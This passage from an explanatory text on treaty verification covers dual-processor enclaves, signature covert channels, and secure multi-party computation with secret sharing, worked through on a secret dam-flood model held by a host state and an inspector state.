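The states could use two processors, one made in each country, and require both to report a valid certificate. The host would then have to defeat both to get a false result accepted. But the model becomes harder to keep secret, since either processor might leak it. The host can keep both machines offline and release only the signed results, but the signatures themselves can leak information. Some signature schemes use a random number of about 256 bits, and a rigged processor could choose that number to encode part of the secret. Twenty bits would be enough to locate the fuel depot in the earlier example. The states should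 therefore use a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature.

Enclaves have one advantage for long-term secrecy. If the program erases the model and the host keeps the machine, the inspector can store only the result and a commitment, and the commitment can be perfectly hiding.

### Computing jointly on two secrets

Neither a zero-knowledge proof nor a single state's enclave session helps when the inspector has a secret model too. Suppose the host's model of the dam allows at most 6 units of inflow a day but includes a secret fault that can jam the gates for a day. The inspector's model does not include the fault, but it allows for storms that bring 15 units a day, based on secret satellite data. The policy is the usual one, which opens the gates at 80.

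- In the host's model, the level can rise from 79 to 85, and then to 91 if the gates jam. It stays below 100.
- In the inspector's model, the level can rise from 79 to 94, and then falls because the gates open. It stays below 100 too.
- If a storm and a jam coincide, the level rises from 79 to 94 and then to 109.

Each state can check the policy in its own model and find it safe. They can discover the flood only by combining their models, which secure multi-party computation lets them do without revealing the models to each other.

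One common method splits every secret number into two random-looking shares. In the field with 101 elements, the host splits its 6 into 58 and 49, keeps 58 and sends 49 to the inspector. The inspector splits its 15 into 90 and 26, sends 90 to the host and keeps 26. To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds. The host gets 148, which is 47 in this field, and the inspector gets 75. These add up to 122, which is 21 in this field, the correct sum. Neither side has seen the other's number.

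Multiplication needs help from random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $ab$, of which each side also holds only shares. To multiply $x$ by $y$, the two sides reveal the masked values $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, and use

$$xy = de + d\,b + e\,a + ab.$$

Both sides know $d$ and $e$, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. The masked values reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the sides use them only once.

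The method therefore requires an exchange for every multiplication. Checking the supermartingale conditions for a model the size of the sepsis example takes about 514,000 multiplications if the possible transitions are secret. At two 32-byte numbers per multiplication, each side would send about 33 megabytes. Comparing hidden numbers and producing the random products in advance would add a lot more data. Two governments could still manage a model of this size, but a large neural network would require them to exchange an enormous amount of data.

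Joint computation doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer, but its secrecy may not last. If a trusted third party hands out the shares of $a$, $b$ and $ab$, the masks protect both models forever. Rival states would struggle to agree on such a party. Without one, they have to generate the shares themselves, using cryptography that a later discovery could break. An opponent that had kept the messages could then recover the model. In that case, a host that needs long-term secrecy is better off with a perfectly hiding proof.

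The states also have to guard against cheating during the computation. Either one could enter an invented model, so the computation should check each input against an earlier commitment, which adds work. One side may also learn the result first and, if it dislikes the result, disconnect before the other side learns it. A state that alters its messages might corrupt the result or learn something about the other's secret.

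Some researchers combine the two techniques, so that several parties with separate secrets produce a single zero-knowledge proof that outsiders can check. *Malicious Security in Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines how secure such joint proofs are when some of the parties don't follow the rules. For a treaty with many members, a joint proof would let third states check the result without taking part in the computation.
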